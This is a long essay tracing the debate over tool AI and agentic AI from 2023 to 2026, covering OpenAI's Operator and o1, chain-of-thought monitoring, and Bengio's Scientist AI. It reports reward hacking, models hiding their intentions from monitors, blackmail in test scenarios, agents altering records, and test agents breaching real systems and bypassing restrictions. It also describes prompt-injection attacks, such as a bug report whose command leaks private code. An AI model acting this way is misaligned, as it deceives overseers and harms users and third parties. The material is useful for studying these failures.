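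Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that such agents avoid problems that arise in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It learned to turn the brick upside down instead. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys after it had more than enough. A language agent can read the instruction "put the red brick on the blue one" or "open the chests", and its model can use common sense to work out what the instruction leaves unsaid.

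They then revised the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that general AI escapes human control with catastrophic results. Each probability assumes the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Smaller reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AI that might | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some systems meet situations in which they seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
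| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | About 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The two revised totals represent the same argument but differ by a factor of nearly 40. A "very substantial" reduction means dividing by ten in one and halving in the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini said they found precise numbers difficult and gave these as illustrations, so the table shows how much their argument would matter if it were right, but it isn't evidence for the argument.

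Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument also assumes that the agent follows the plan it writes down. They defended this assumption by saying that the model inside a language agent doesn't know it is controlling anything, so it has no reason to mislead. This was already doubtful in 2023, because a ReAct prompt begins by listing the actions the model can take, and OpenAI's plugins worked the same way. Turpin and colleagues had also found that models' written reasons sometimes omitted what had actually influenced their answers, though Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini said they couldn't reproduce this with GPT-4.

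Habryka agreed with Christiano that readable agents would be safer but didn't expect the industry to keep building them. He thought the fastest route to good agents was to train the whole system by reinforcement learning in complicated environments, and that few methods would make AI harder to check. Christiano expected such training to add only a little, and offered to bet that writing out thoughts and using tools would matter more and more. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conceded that agents trained by reinforcement learning would attract money if they performed better.

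Nothing suggests that developers chose scaffolds in 2023 because of these arguments, most of which appeared after the scaffolds. Developers could build a scaffold for almost nothing, without the great expense of training a model to act. Christiano himself doubted that such ideas depended on any particular person, because several people had invented them independently.

### OpenAI's paper on governing agents

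In December 2023 OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, which depends on how difficult a system's goals are, how complicated its surroundings are, how well it adapts to surprises and how little supervision it needs. By this standard, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real tasks.

In one example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have done the shopping themselves. Since each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues wanted agreement in advance on what each should do.

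They proposed seven practices. The people responsible for an agent should test whether it suits its task, limit its actions and require approval for important ones, and give it cautious default behaviour, such as not spending money unnecessarily. They should also make its reasoning readable, have a second AI monitor it, make it traceable to a person and ensure that someone can always switch it off.

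The paper acknowledges the weaknesses. A person who has to approve many actions quickly may become a "rubber stamp". An agent barred from some action might persuade someone by email to do it. The written reasoning may not be what the model relied on, and it may grow too long for anyone to read. Using the same model as a monitor could double the running cost, so companies competing on price would be tempted to do without one. Many of these points had appeared years earlier in the arguments over tools and oracles, but now a company that was building the systems was raising them.

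Shavit and colleagues also describe adoption races. A software company that suspects a rival of using coding agents without supervision may feel it has to do the same, even if every company would prefer to go slower. Gwern had cited this kind of pressure as a reason tools would lose to agents, but Shavit and colleagues used it to argue for shared standards.

The paper says that agents could be very useful and that more capable ones are "on the horizon", but it takes no position on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. It also says that its seven practices can't fully deal with the risks of existing systems, let alone catastrophic risks from advanced ones. It doesn't discuss whether OpenAI should build agents or something else instead. OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for research on the effects of agents and on making them safe.

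OpenAI had publicly committed itself to agents well before it had a chat assistant to sell. Its Charter, which the paper quotes, defines general AI, the company's goal, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI may still have debated in private whether to build agents, and a paper about governing them has some reason to take them as given.

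## Late 2024–2026: models trained to act, and the reasons developers gave

In 2023 Owen Cotton-Barratt hoped that developers would keep an AI's agency in a readable scaffold and avoid training models to succeed at large tasks. The leading laboratories soon began the kind of training he had advised against. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model it had trained to reason, using reinforcement learning. A month later Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer. In January 2025 OpenAI combined the two abilities in Operator, an agent that used websites for customers.

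### Scoring the whole task

OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, wrote a chain of thought before answering, setting out the intermediate steps that led to the answer. Earlier models could do this when asked, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to do it well. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to recognise its mistakes and try another approach when one failed. It solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam in a single attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. Its results kept improving with more training and with more time to reason before answering.

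Developers can train a model to act in much the same way. Suppose they want one that can find the choir's secretary a hall for 12 May for under £200. They build imitation booking sites, have the model attempt the task eight times, and give an attempt 1 point if it ends with a suitable booking and 0 if it doesn't. In one simple version of reinforcement learning, every step of an attempt then becomes more or less likely in proportion to

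*A* = *r* − *m*,

where *r* is the attempt's score and *m* is the average score of all eight. If two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each step in those two gets a push of +0.75 and each step in the six failures gets −0.25.

Nobody has to rate the individual clicks. Training reinforces some useless steps because they were part of a success, but this averages out over many thousands of attempts. The model keeps the habits that help it finish the task, such as checking the date before paying or going back when a page fails to load.

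Recovering from mistakes is especially valuable in long tasks. In the earlier 20-step example, a model with a 95% chance of getting each step right had only a 36% chance of finishing. If it learns to repair half of its mistakes, its chance of success per step rises to 97.5% and its chance of finishing rises to 60%.

Scoring only the result is dangerous because a model that books the hall by guessing a staff password gets the same point as one that fills in the form, unless the developers notice and penalise it. Schulman's reassurance about RLHF doesn't apply to such a model either, because he assumed developers score one message at a time.

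All three senses of "agent" now applied to one product, Operator. Auto-GPT had web access but no training for the work, and o1 had the training but mostly answered questions. Operator had both the access and the training. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that imitating examples taught the model to read a screen and click accurately, while reinforcement learning gave it "error correction, and the ability to adapt to unexpected events". The behavioural definitions of agency require this ability to get past obstacles. Ordinary software still took the screenshots and moved the cursor, but the network itself could now deal with a problem such as a sold-out ticket.

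Habryka had correctly predicted that developers would train whole systems this way. Christiano was right that written thoughts and tools would matter more and more, but he seems to have underestimated the importance of training, since much of o1's advantage came from reinforcement learning on its written thoughts.

### A safety argument for releasing an agent early

Anthropic's first computer-using model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software sent it a picture of the screen, and the model worked out how many pixels to move the cursor and where to click. Anthropic trained it on a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor, and its researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

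The model still did poorly at ordinary computer tasks. It completed 14.9% of those in the OSWorld benchmark, while the next best system completed 7.7% and people usually complete 70–75%. While Anthropic was filming a coding demonstration, the model switched from its task to browsing photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* gives usefulness as the main reason for the work. People do a vast amount of work on computers, and developers had previously needed to build special tools for models, as OpenAI did with WebGPT's text browser. A model that could use a mouse and keyboard could in principle use any program.

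Anthropic also thought it was better to add computer use while the stakes were low, when it could deal with any problems, than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. It grades models by the safeguards they need, and this model was still below the levels meant for catastrophic risks. Hilton had defended WebGPT's internet access with a similar argument for starting early.

This argument is good if every developer will eventually let its models use computers, but much weaker if a developer could decide never to do so, because then there would be no later, riskier introduction to avoid. Anthropic called computer use "the next frontier" and didn't discuss leaving it out. Its safety reasoning affected the timing of the release and the precautions taken, but not whether it built an agent.

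In one precaution that recalls the older debate, Anthropic kept the model off the internet during training, citing safety. This fits the WebGPT team's warning about web access during training, and Amodei, who ran Anthropic, had advised on the work that led to WebGPT. Anthropic's reason is therefore on record, as is a plausible route by which the warning could have reached the company. But the precaution seems to have hindered training little, since a calculator and a text editor were enough to teach the skill.

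### Operator

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) openly describes the product as taking AI "from a passive tool to an active participant in the digital ecosystem". OpenAI expected Operator to save users time on jobs such as ordering groceries, and to help companies get more of their visitors to buy something. It worked with Instacart, StubHub, Uber and several other companies. OpenAI first released Operator to a small group of paying users in the United States so that it could learn from their experience. This was a safety reason for releasing the product gradually, but not for choosing to build an agent.

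The people involved knew the earlier arguments. Reiichiro Nakano, who had led the WebGPT paper, was one of Operator's two research leads, and Shunyu Yao, who had introduced the ReAct pattern, was a core contributor. WebGPT's team had considered its risk very low partly because it couldn't fill in forms, but three years later OpenAI advertised filling in forms as one of Operator's uses.

This time OpenAI applied a published standard, which prohibited release if a model's risk was above "medium" after safeguards in any of four categories, including autonomy. OpenAI tested Operator's autonomy with three main tasks that a model might need to do to support itself without people. Operator rented a powerful computer in 60% of attempts, but it never got another language model running or set up a service that sold access to one. It often misread long strings of characters on the screen. OpenAI rated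 the risk as low, which was reasonable for this model, but the rating depended on the model's clumsiness, which OpenAI was trying to eliminate.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports a success rate of 38.1% on OSWorld, three months after Anthropic reported 14.9%. In another test, OpenAI asked the model to find a London concert hall for 150 people for under £90 an hour, with parking and wheelchair access. The model succeeded eight times out of ten when the request gave exact hours and suggested using the website's filters, but only three times out of ten without that help.

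### Asking before paying

Operator worked much like the travel agent that waits for approval before buying a ticket. OpenAI trained it to ask the user before taking actions with outside effects, such as placing an order or deleting emails. Users had to enter their passwords and card details themselves. On email sites, Operator stopped if the user looked at another page. It also refused to trade shares or make bank transfers.

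To see how much this helped, OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 everyday requests. It made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to undo, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that its precautions, mainly the requests for confirmation, reduced the risk by about 90%. A person who gave the unprotected model ten such tasks a day could expect a serious mistake every two days. With a 90% reduction, that would fall to one every 20 days.

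Checking also takes much less time than in Gwern's calculation, where a person checks all the work. Operator's user checks it only at a few important moments, which may take seconds. Yudkowsky had written that developers keep a human involved when the human's advice is worth the trouble of getting it, and for a purchase it clearly is.

In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues had recommended approval for important actions, cautious default behaviour and a second AI as a monitor. Operator had all three, and Sandhini Agarwal is listed as a contributor to it. It is therefore easy to establish why Operator had these safeguards and how the recommendations reached it. But customers don't want an agent that places the wrong order, so a company that knew nothing about AI safety would probably have added a confirmation step too.

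But there was already some pressure to train models that act without asking. One of the OSWorld tasks that OpenAI published gives the model "full authority to execute any action without my permission" in a list of tips after the request, and adds that nobody will be watching. An agent can't ask questions in a test of how much it can finish alone, so developers who compete on such tests have a reason to train models that don't need to.

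In July 2025 OpenAI replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent, which could also run programs and read a user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in every test that involved completing a payment. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory of earlier conversations, restricted its programs' access to the network and still required users to watch it on sensitive sites. OpenAI said it "may revisit" each of these limits, which left it free to do as Karnofsky had proposed and remove checks gradually as they proved unnecessary.

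### Hijacking and the model's own goals

OpenAI also gave prompt injection as a reason for many of these limits. Its testers had already managed such attacks with plugins in 2023. In one OpenAI example, an email contains instructions for Operator to open a link and take a survey. In 31 scenarios of this type that had worked against older versions, the attacks succeeded 62% of the time without defences and 23% after OpenAI had trained the model to resist them. A separate monitor caught 76 of 77 attempted attacks and wrongly stopped the agent on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.

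OpenAI gave Codex, its agent for writing software, no internet access by default because of the same concern. When OpenAI made access available in June 2025, it warned users about a false bug report, an example that *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025) reproduces. The report contains instructions to run a command and describe the error, but the command also sends the user's latest private code to a stranger. OpenAI let users limit Codex to chosen websites and to requests that only fetch information. It placed a similar limit on the programs that ChatGPT agent ran.

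These rules are almost the same as the ones for WebGPT's browser, which could also only fetch pages, but they address a different danger. Nakano and colleagues had imagined a model that edits Wikipedia to support its own answers. OpenAI was now worried about strangers taking control of a well-behaved model. Boxing, which in the older debate was supposed to protect the world from the AI, is used in Codex to protect the user's code from outsiders.

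A network restriction helps with both dangers, because it blocks a harmful request whatever the reason for it. Other defences help with only one. A monitor that looks for suspicious text on the screen won't detect a model guessing a password as the quickest way to finish its task. Training a model to ignore instructions from strangers doesn't change the aims it has picked up elsewhere.

OpenAI grouped Operator's risks by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned". It used "misaligned model" to mean one that makes a harmful mistake, such as buying the wrong product. The older worry that an AI might have goals of its own that conflict with people's appeared mainly in the autonomy tests.

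Anthropic studied that worry. It uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases where a model follows its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. In earlier tests using invented scenarios, its researchers found that leading models would commit blackmail, and the company has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

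Prompt injection harms paying customers immediately, so every company selling an agent has a good reason to prevent it, regardless of the debate over tool AI. Ordinary computer security explains why a coding agent would be kept offline at least as well as the argument about boxing AI does, as was true of the code interpreter in 2023.

### The reasoning that OpenAI left unsupervised

OpenAI trained o1 to reach correct answers but tried not to train its chain of thought to look good, and it hid the chain of thought from users. In 2024 OpenAI explained that it might later want to read a model's reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating someone. It said this would work only if the model could express its thoughts "in unaltered form".

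Suppose a model is learning to book halls and writes, "The form is slow, so I'll guess the staff password." If its developers penalise sentences like this, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer guessing passwords or by guessing them without mentioning it. The penalty alone can't distinguish the two. In experiments at OpenAI in 2025, models in training often stated their plans openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and another model could catch them. When developers strongly supervised the reasoning itself, models could learn to hide their intentions and go on misbehaving.

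Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning from users to avoid pressure to supervise it. If users could read the raw text, they would complain about rude or alarming passages, and the company would be tempted to train the model not to write them. OpenAI instead showed users a summary written by the model.

There was also a commercial reason. A rival that can read a model's reasoning can train its own model on it, a practice called distillation. Pachocki says that preventing this was a secondary reason and that monitoring was explicitly the bigger priority throughout. OpenAI's 2024 announcement lists user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring without ranking them. OpenAI therefore cited monitoring from the start, but Pachocki published the claim that it was the main reason two years later, and he has an interest in making that claim.

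Commercial motives could easily explain why OpenAI hid the reasoning. They explain less well why it left the reasoning unsupervised, although scoring only final answers is also simple and cheap. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no obvious connection to the safety debate, released a reasoning model that it had also trained mainly by scoring answers, because that worked. It let users read the whole chain of reasoning. Unlike DeepSeek, OpenAI made a rule of leaving the reasoning unsupervised and said it would keep the rule so that the reasoning could be monitored.

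It is not entirely clear how strict the rule was. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had built its safety policies into o1's chain of thought and taught the model to reason about them. This is hard to reconcile with a promise not to train policy compliance into the chain, unless OpenAI used different methods for the two or treated them as different stages of training.

The decision partly resembles the case for tool AI. Karnofsky wanted a program that would show people how it had reached its conclusions, and Christiano later defended agents whose steps people could read. But Karnofsky wanted people to inspect a plan before carrying it out themselves, while OpenAI wanted to supervise a model that would increasingly act alone. Neither OpenAI in its announcement nor Pachocki in his account traced the idea to tools or oracles. It more likely came from safety researchers' broader concern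 that a trained system might conceal what it is doing. So although the decision is good evidence that safety reasoning influenced a design, it is weak evidence that the debate over tool AI did.

The benefit has also been shrinking. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring promising but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Their co-authors included Barnes, who had helped suggest WebGPT, and Bengio, who was working on AI without agency. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. OpenAI later published another encouraging result, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

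By September 2026 Pachocki, who had signed the 2025 appeal, was describing OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring as "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do much more without writing anything down. Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had noticed less visible reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model.

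OpenAI could follow its rule against training the chain of thought perfectly and still lose most of the benefit, because the rule can't ensure that a model needs one. Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly slow AI progress, but they didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra.

### From "mere tools" to models with values

In early 2025 OpenAI described its approach to safety in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It had once expected general AI to arrive in a single leap, so being very cautious with existing models would have been sensible practice for that moment. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and thought the best way to make each one safe was to release the one before and learn from it. It said that people would remain in control, and that misaligned AI might do things "on behalf of its user" with unintended consequences.

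The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought most of the document was very good, but in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* he objected that OpenAI was assuming AI would stay a "mere tool" however capable it became. He accepted that this was possible in theory. But he expected people to give an AI a goal if it had none, make it an agent if it wasn't one, and remove the human from the loop as soon as the human stopped contributing. He thought competition would push everyone this way even if the technical problem of alignment had been solved.

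This is Gwern's economic argument, and by 2025 a large part of it had come true. But Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI was a little unfair. In the same statement, OpenAI also discussed systems that copy themselves or change their objectives, and said that people must still be able to switch them off. It added that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might release technologies developed by the AI "rather than the AI itself". That would be a real restriction on agents, quite close to Karnofsky's original idea, but OpenAI raised it only as a possibility.

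Humans were still contributing in September 2026. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that month that its researchers' agents still needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. People also continued to choose research priorities. Mowshowitz's prediction about the loop is therefore still open, though a large minority of those tasks needed no help.

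Pachocki's essay appeared the same month and had a very different tone from the 2025 statement. "We may be used to thinking of AI as tools," he wrote, "but some agents will be pursuing their own objectives." He expected these agents to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. Mowshowitz called the essay an excellent warning.

The change is somewhat smaller than it sounds, because in that passage Pachocki is discussing agents that somebody has deliberately trained to do harm and that then go further than their operator intended. But he is also worried about OpenAI's own models. He distinguishes goal alignment, which roughly means trying to do what one is asked, from value alignment, which means acting reasonably when instructions are unclear or the situation is new. A tool needs only goal alignment, because a person decides what to do with the result. Pachocki thinks value alignment matters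 more in the long term, since developers can't foresee every situation an agent will meet.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character and priorities that Anthropic wants its models to have. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to write examples and rank possible answers.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules. Rules are easier to check and harder to talk a model out of, but they fail in situations nobody anticipated. The group also worries that training a model to follow a bad rule could affect its behaviour elsewhere. For example, if developers train it to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't help the person, it may learn to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

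Anthropic wants Claude to have good values, but also to put human oversight ahead of its other ethical principles for now, because imperfect training could unintentionally give a model harmful values. If a person with the proper authority tells Claude to stop, it may object but shouldn't resist.

The constitution also says that Anthropic wants Claude to help solve humanity's problems "not as a tool but as a collaborative and active participant". OpenAI had used the words "active participant" about Operator a year earlier. Askell and colleagues add that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe, and that Anthropic's commercial success depends on Claude and is central to its mission.

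One of the listed authors is Holden Karnofsky, who had been the best-known advocate of tool AI. In 2011 he argued that a tool would make research into giving AI good goals largely irrelevant, though the Singularity Institute said everyone would have to solve that problem. He had stopped relying on the distinction between tools and agents by 2016. Fifteen years after making his argument, he was at a company that built agents, where he helped to write a long description of the values an AI should have. The document doesn't show which parts he wrote.

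### What the training has produced

Bengio and colleagues had warned that reinforcement learning gives models goals. When OpenAI tested o1 before release, it found instances of reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The "Let's hack" plans that OpenAI found in 2025 were another example. Anthropic has since collected cases of agents altering records, hiding changes to code and mislabelling transcripts. A model that hacks its reward is pursuing a different aim from the one its developers intended, although that aim is far more limited than taking over the world.

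In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems without permission while the company was testing their hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported a similar problem. In the four cases it eventually found, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a testing partner had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

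The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in a test where Claude Mythos 5 tried to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and did things that affected real people and organisations. This behaviour is harder to attribute to a false belief that the model was in a simulation without internet access. In all these tests, the usual safeguards against hacking were deliberately switched off.

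Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security, the models' motivated reasoning (arguing themselves into convenient conclusions), and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. According to Pachocki, motivated reasoning can arise when developers train a model with generally good intentions hard enough on very difficult objectives. The model can learn to bend its good-sounding thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. He also admits that OpenAI's agents, in their own incident, kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke the spirit of other things they had been taught.

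The models pursued the tasks they were given but ignored the limits, without needing a secret plan of their own. This is closer to Yudkowsky's story of the cheap cure than to an oracle plotting its escape. It is also a problem for Drexler's hope that bounded tasks would keep AI safe. He was right that a service whose job ends at a fixed time has little reason to seize power, but a model can do considerable damage before then if it treats every obstacle as something to get around.

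Milder versions appeared in other evaluations and in Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The effects were minimal, and Anthropic considered the cases much less serious than the earlier ones, but in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Error correction makes an agent useful when a page fails to load, but a model can have difficulty distinguishing a locked page from a broken one.

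The incidents also bear on the argument about boxing, or keeping an AI offline. Christiano had warned in 2022 that boxing could give developers a false sense of safety, and that is roughly what happened when a supposedly sealed test was connected to the internet. A box that worked would have prevented the damage, though. The UK institute no longer gives models internet access as standard in such tests, and in October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's suspension is one of the clearer cases of restraint, because it makes the tests less realistic and the company gave its reason at the time. It came after real incidents, as Christiano had said it would, and it doesn't apply to the agents Anthropic sells.

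## 2025–2026: new proposals for AI that is not an agent

In February 2025, a month after OpenAI released Operator, a group led by Yoshua Bengio proposed Scientist AI, a powerful AI that would have no goals. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* sets out the design.

Bengio's group started with the argument against agents and chose the data, the training and the form of the answers to fit it, whereas the leading laboratories had started with whatever made their models more capable and then added safeguards. The group's design therefore gives an idea of what a company would have had to build, and give up, if it had also started with that argument.

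### Theories in place of goals

Bengio's group divided agency into intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the ways a system can act on the world. They argued that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent this. A completely paralysed person, for example, may have intelligence and goals but can't act on them. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence and drop the goals. As a further precaution, it would only be able to report probabilities.

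They define a system as having a goal if it prefers some outcome for reasons that don't come from the evidence. A program that labels photographs as cats or dogs has no goal if training only makes its probabilities fit the photographs, but it gains a preference if its developers penalize mistakes about cats twice as heavily as mistakes about dogs.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a weight. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to work out how likely an answer is to be true.

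Suppose a beekeeper wants to know whether a mite treatment will save a dying colony. The world model might give 70% to the theory that mites are killing the bees and 30% to the theory that a pesticide is. If the treated colony has an 80% chance of surviving mites and a 10% chance of surviving the pesticide, the inference machine reports

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59,

or 59%. A system that settled on the likelier theory would report 80%. The averaging matters most when a mistake would do harm. If the treatment kills bees that the pesticide has already weakened, the less likely theory keeps that danger in the answer.

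A theory's weight depends on how well it explains the data and how short its description is. Each extra bit of description halves the starting weight, so a theory that is ten bits longer than its rival must explain the data about 1,000 times better to reach the same weight. Bengio's group expected this to keep out theories with hidden aims of their own, because describing an aim takes many extra bits.

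Scientist AI does less than Karnofsky's tool, which went through the possible treatments and reported the best one. Scientist AI's inference machine only evaluates answers that someone gives it. It also starts afresh with every question, so it can't pursue anything from one conversation to the next.

Karnofsky had also hoped that tools would help people build safe agents, and Bengio's group had a similar plan. The group wanted human scientists to use Scientist AI to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. The group thought the world might need one as a defence if somebody else released a dangerous agent.

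They acknowledged that the methods for finding theories had so far worked only on small problems in particular subjects. In the short term, they planned to fine-tune an existing language model to judge whether another AI's actions were dangerous.

### Recording who said what

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit research organisation, in June 2025 to develop the plan. A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) made the case more formally in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, with definitions, requirements and a theorem. Their funders include the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky used to run. They also cite the 2012 oracle paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which further connects their work to the older debate.

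Research on oracles had mostly been about how to contain a superintelligence once it existed, as Karnofsky complained in 2012. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train an AI that is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

An ordinary language model learns to write what people write, including their lies and threats. Bengio and colleagues would start by having software label every record in the training data as either an observed fact or something that somebody said. If a forum user writes "The pesticide killed my bees", the record becomes "On 3 May a forum user wrote that the pesticide killed their bees", which is true even if the user was mistaken. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations can go in as plain facts.

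The predictor then has to explain why the user wrote the sentence. Its possible explanations must always include that the pesticide did kill the bees, but they can include others, such as that the user sells a rival product. The beekeeper can later ask whether the pesticide killed the bees and get a probability. A base model would be more likely to produce what a forum user might say.

The training objective is different too. Let *P* stand for the probabilities that follow from the data by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and *Q* for the predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues require an objective *J* with

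*J*(*Q*) = 0 if *Q* = *P*, and *J*(*Q*) > 0 otherwise.

Developers train the predictor to reduce *J*, which doesn't depend on whether people like an answer or what happens after they read it. Developers also must not compare two versions of the predictor and keep the one whose answers led to better results. They may record those results for a later training run, but only as facts for the next predictor to explain.

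Bengio and colleagues call this rule consequence-invariance. It excludes both RLHF and reinforcement learning on whole tasks, because they reward a model for the effects of what it writes or does. The ChatGPT of 2022 looked like a tool because it only wrote text, but its developers had already trained it with RLHF, which breaks the rule.

### What the theorem covers

No real predictor will match *P* exactly. Bengio and colleagues therefore had to consider imperfect ones, including a predictor that is accurate about most things but keeps judging a harmful plan to be safe. Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

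chance ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before any training, all the possible predictors could be sorted into groups whose members have about the same value of *J*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in every group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is no more than one in 10,000.

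The proof is short, but the result is useful only if *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many mistakes that fit together. In one of their examples, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages. For the chatbot to gradually harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 important messages to each of them. If each mistake has a 1% chance and the mistakes are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

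Bengio and colleagues offer this calculation only as a rough illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the probability is tiny only because the calculation does assume it. A predictor that misunderstood one kind of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the chance would then be closer to 1%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a systematic misunderstanding could be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would usually conflict with other evidence and so increase *J*.

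They argue that *C* is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. They admit that nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would disprove a low estimate of *R*, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

The theorem doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor, harm from honest mistakes, prompt injection, or the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

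In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue in detail that a predictor of this kind would be safe, but they report no trained system and give no evidence of how well one would work. They list what the labelling software must do but give no algorithm for it, and they leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. They don't want to start from an existing language model, although they suggest fine-tuning one as an experiment. By contrast, the 2017 paper that introduced RLHF included a trained system, a simulated robot that did backflips.

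### A predictor inside a system that acts

Bengio and colleagues expect people to use AI that acts. They would put the agency in a scaffold whose code people can read, and have the predictor check the scaffold's actions before it takes them.

Suppose an AI agent manages the beekeeper's hives and proposes a stronger dose. The scaffold queries the predictor for the chance that the colony dies if the agent gives the dose and the chance that it dies if the agent does nothing. It then compares the log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), of the two. If the chance of death rises from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by 0.70, so a scaffold that allows a rise of at most 0.5 blocks the dose.

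The same limit would allow an action that raised the chance from 40% to 50%, because the log-odds rise by only 0.41. Log-odds are very sensitive to changes in small risks. This suits disasters that should almost never happen, but people must therefore choose the limit with a particular harm in mind. The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which may be wrong for a colony that is already dying.

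The scaffold can also use tools. It might search for reports of mites nearby, label them as things people said and add them to the question. Bengio and colleagues allow this only when it makes the current answer more accurate. If a learned program chooses the searches, its developers should reward it for the answer's accuracy, not for what happens afterwards.

The whole system may therefore be an agent even though the predictor isn't one. The scaffold may call an ordinary, untrusted agent and have the predictor check its proposals. This resembles the readable agents that Christiano and Cotton-Barratt favoured in 2023. But Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such an agent and the case for its safety to future work.

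Somebody could also leave out the checks. Bengio's group acknowledged in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a loop like Tallinn's master program of 2011 would turn Scientist AI into an agent. They proposed having a second copy screen questions and answers for danger, but accepted that technical measures wouldn't be enough without laws and treaties.

### Influence, experiments and competition

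A system that only answers questions can still influence people. Bengio and colleagues analyse an abstract case in which a forecast partly causes what it predicts. A bank could be in a similar position if its chance of failing equalled any forecast the predictor published between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range would be correct, so accuracy alone couldn't determine which one to publish.

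Armstrong's counterfactual oracle avoided this problem by describing a world in which nobody reads the answer, and Bengio's group suggested similar questions in 2025. In the 2026 design, the scaffold works out what would follow from publishing each forecast. It then uses a written rule to choose among the forecasts that would come true, such as picking the one with the lowest risk of harm. In the bank example, it would publish 25%.

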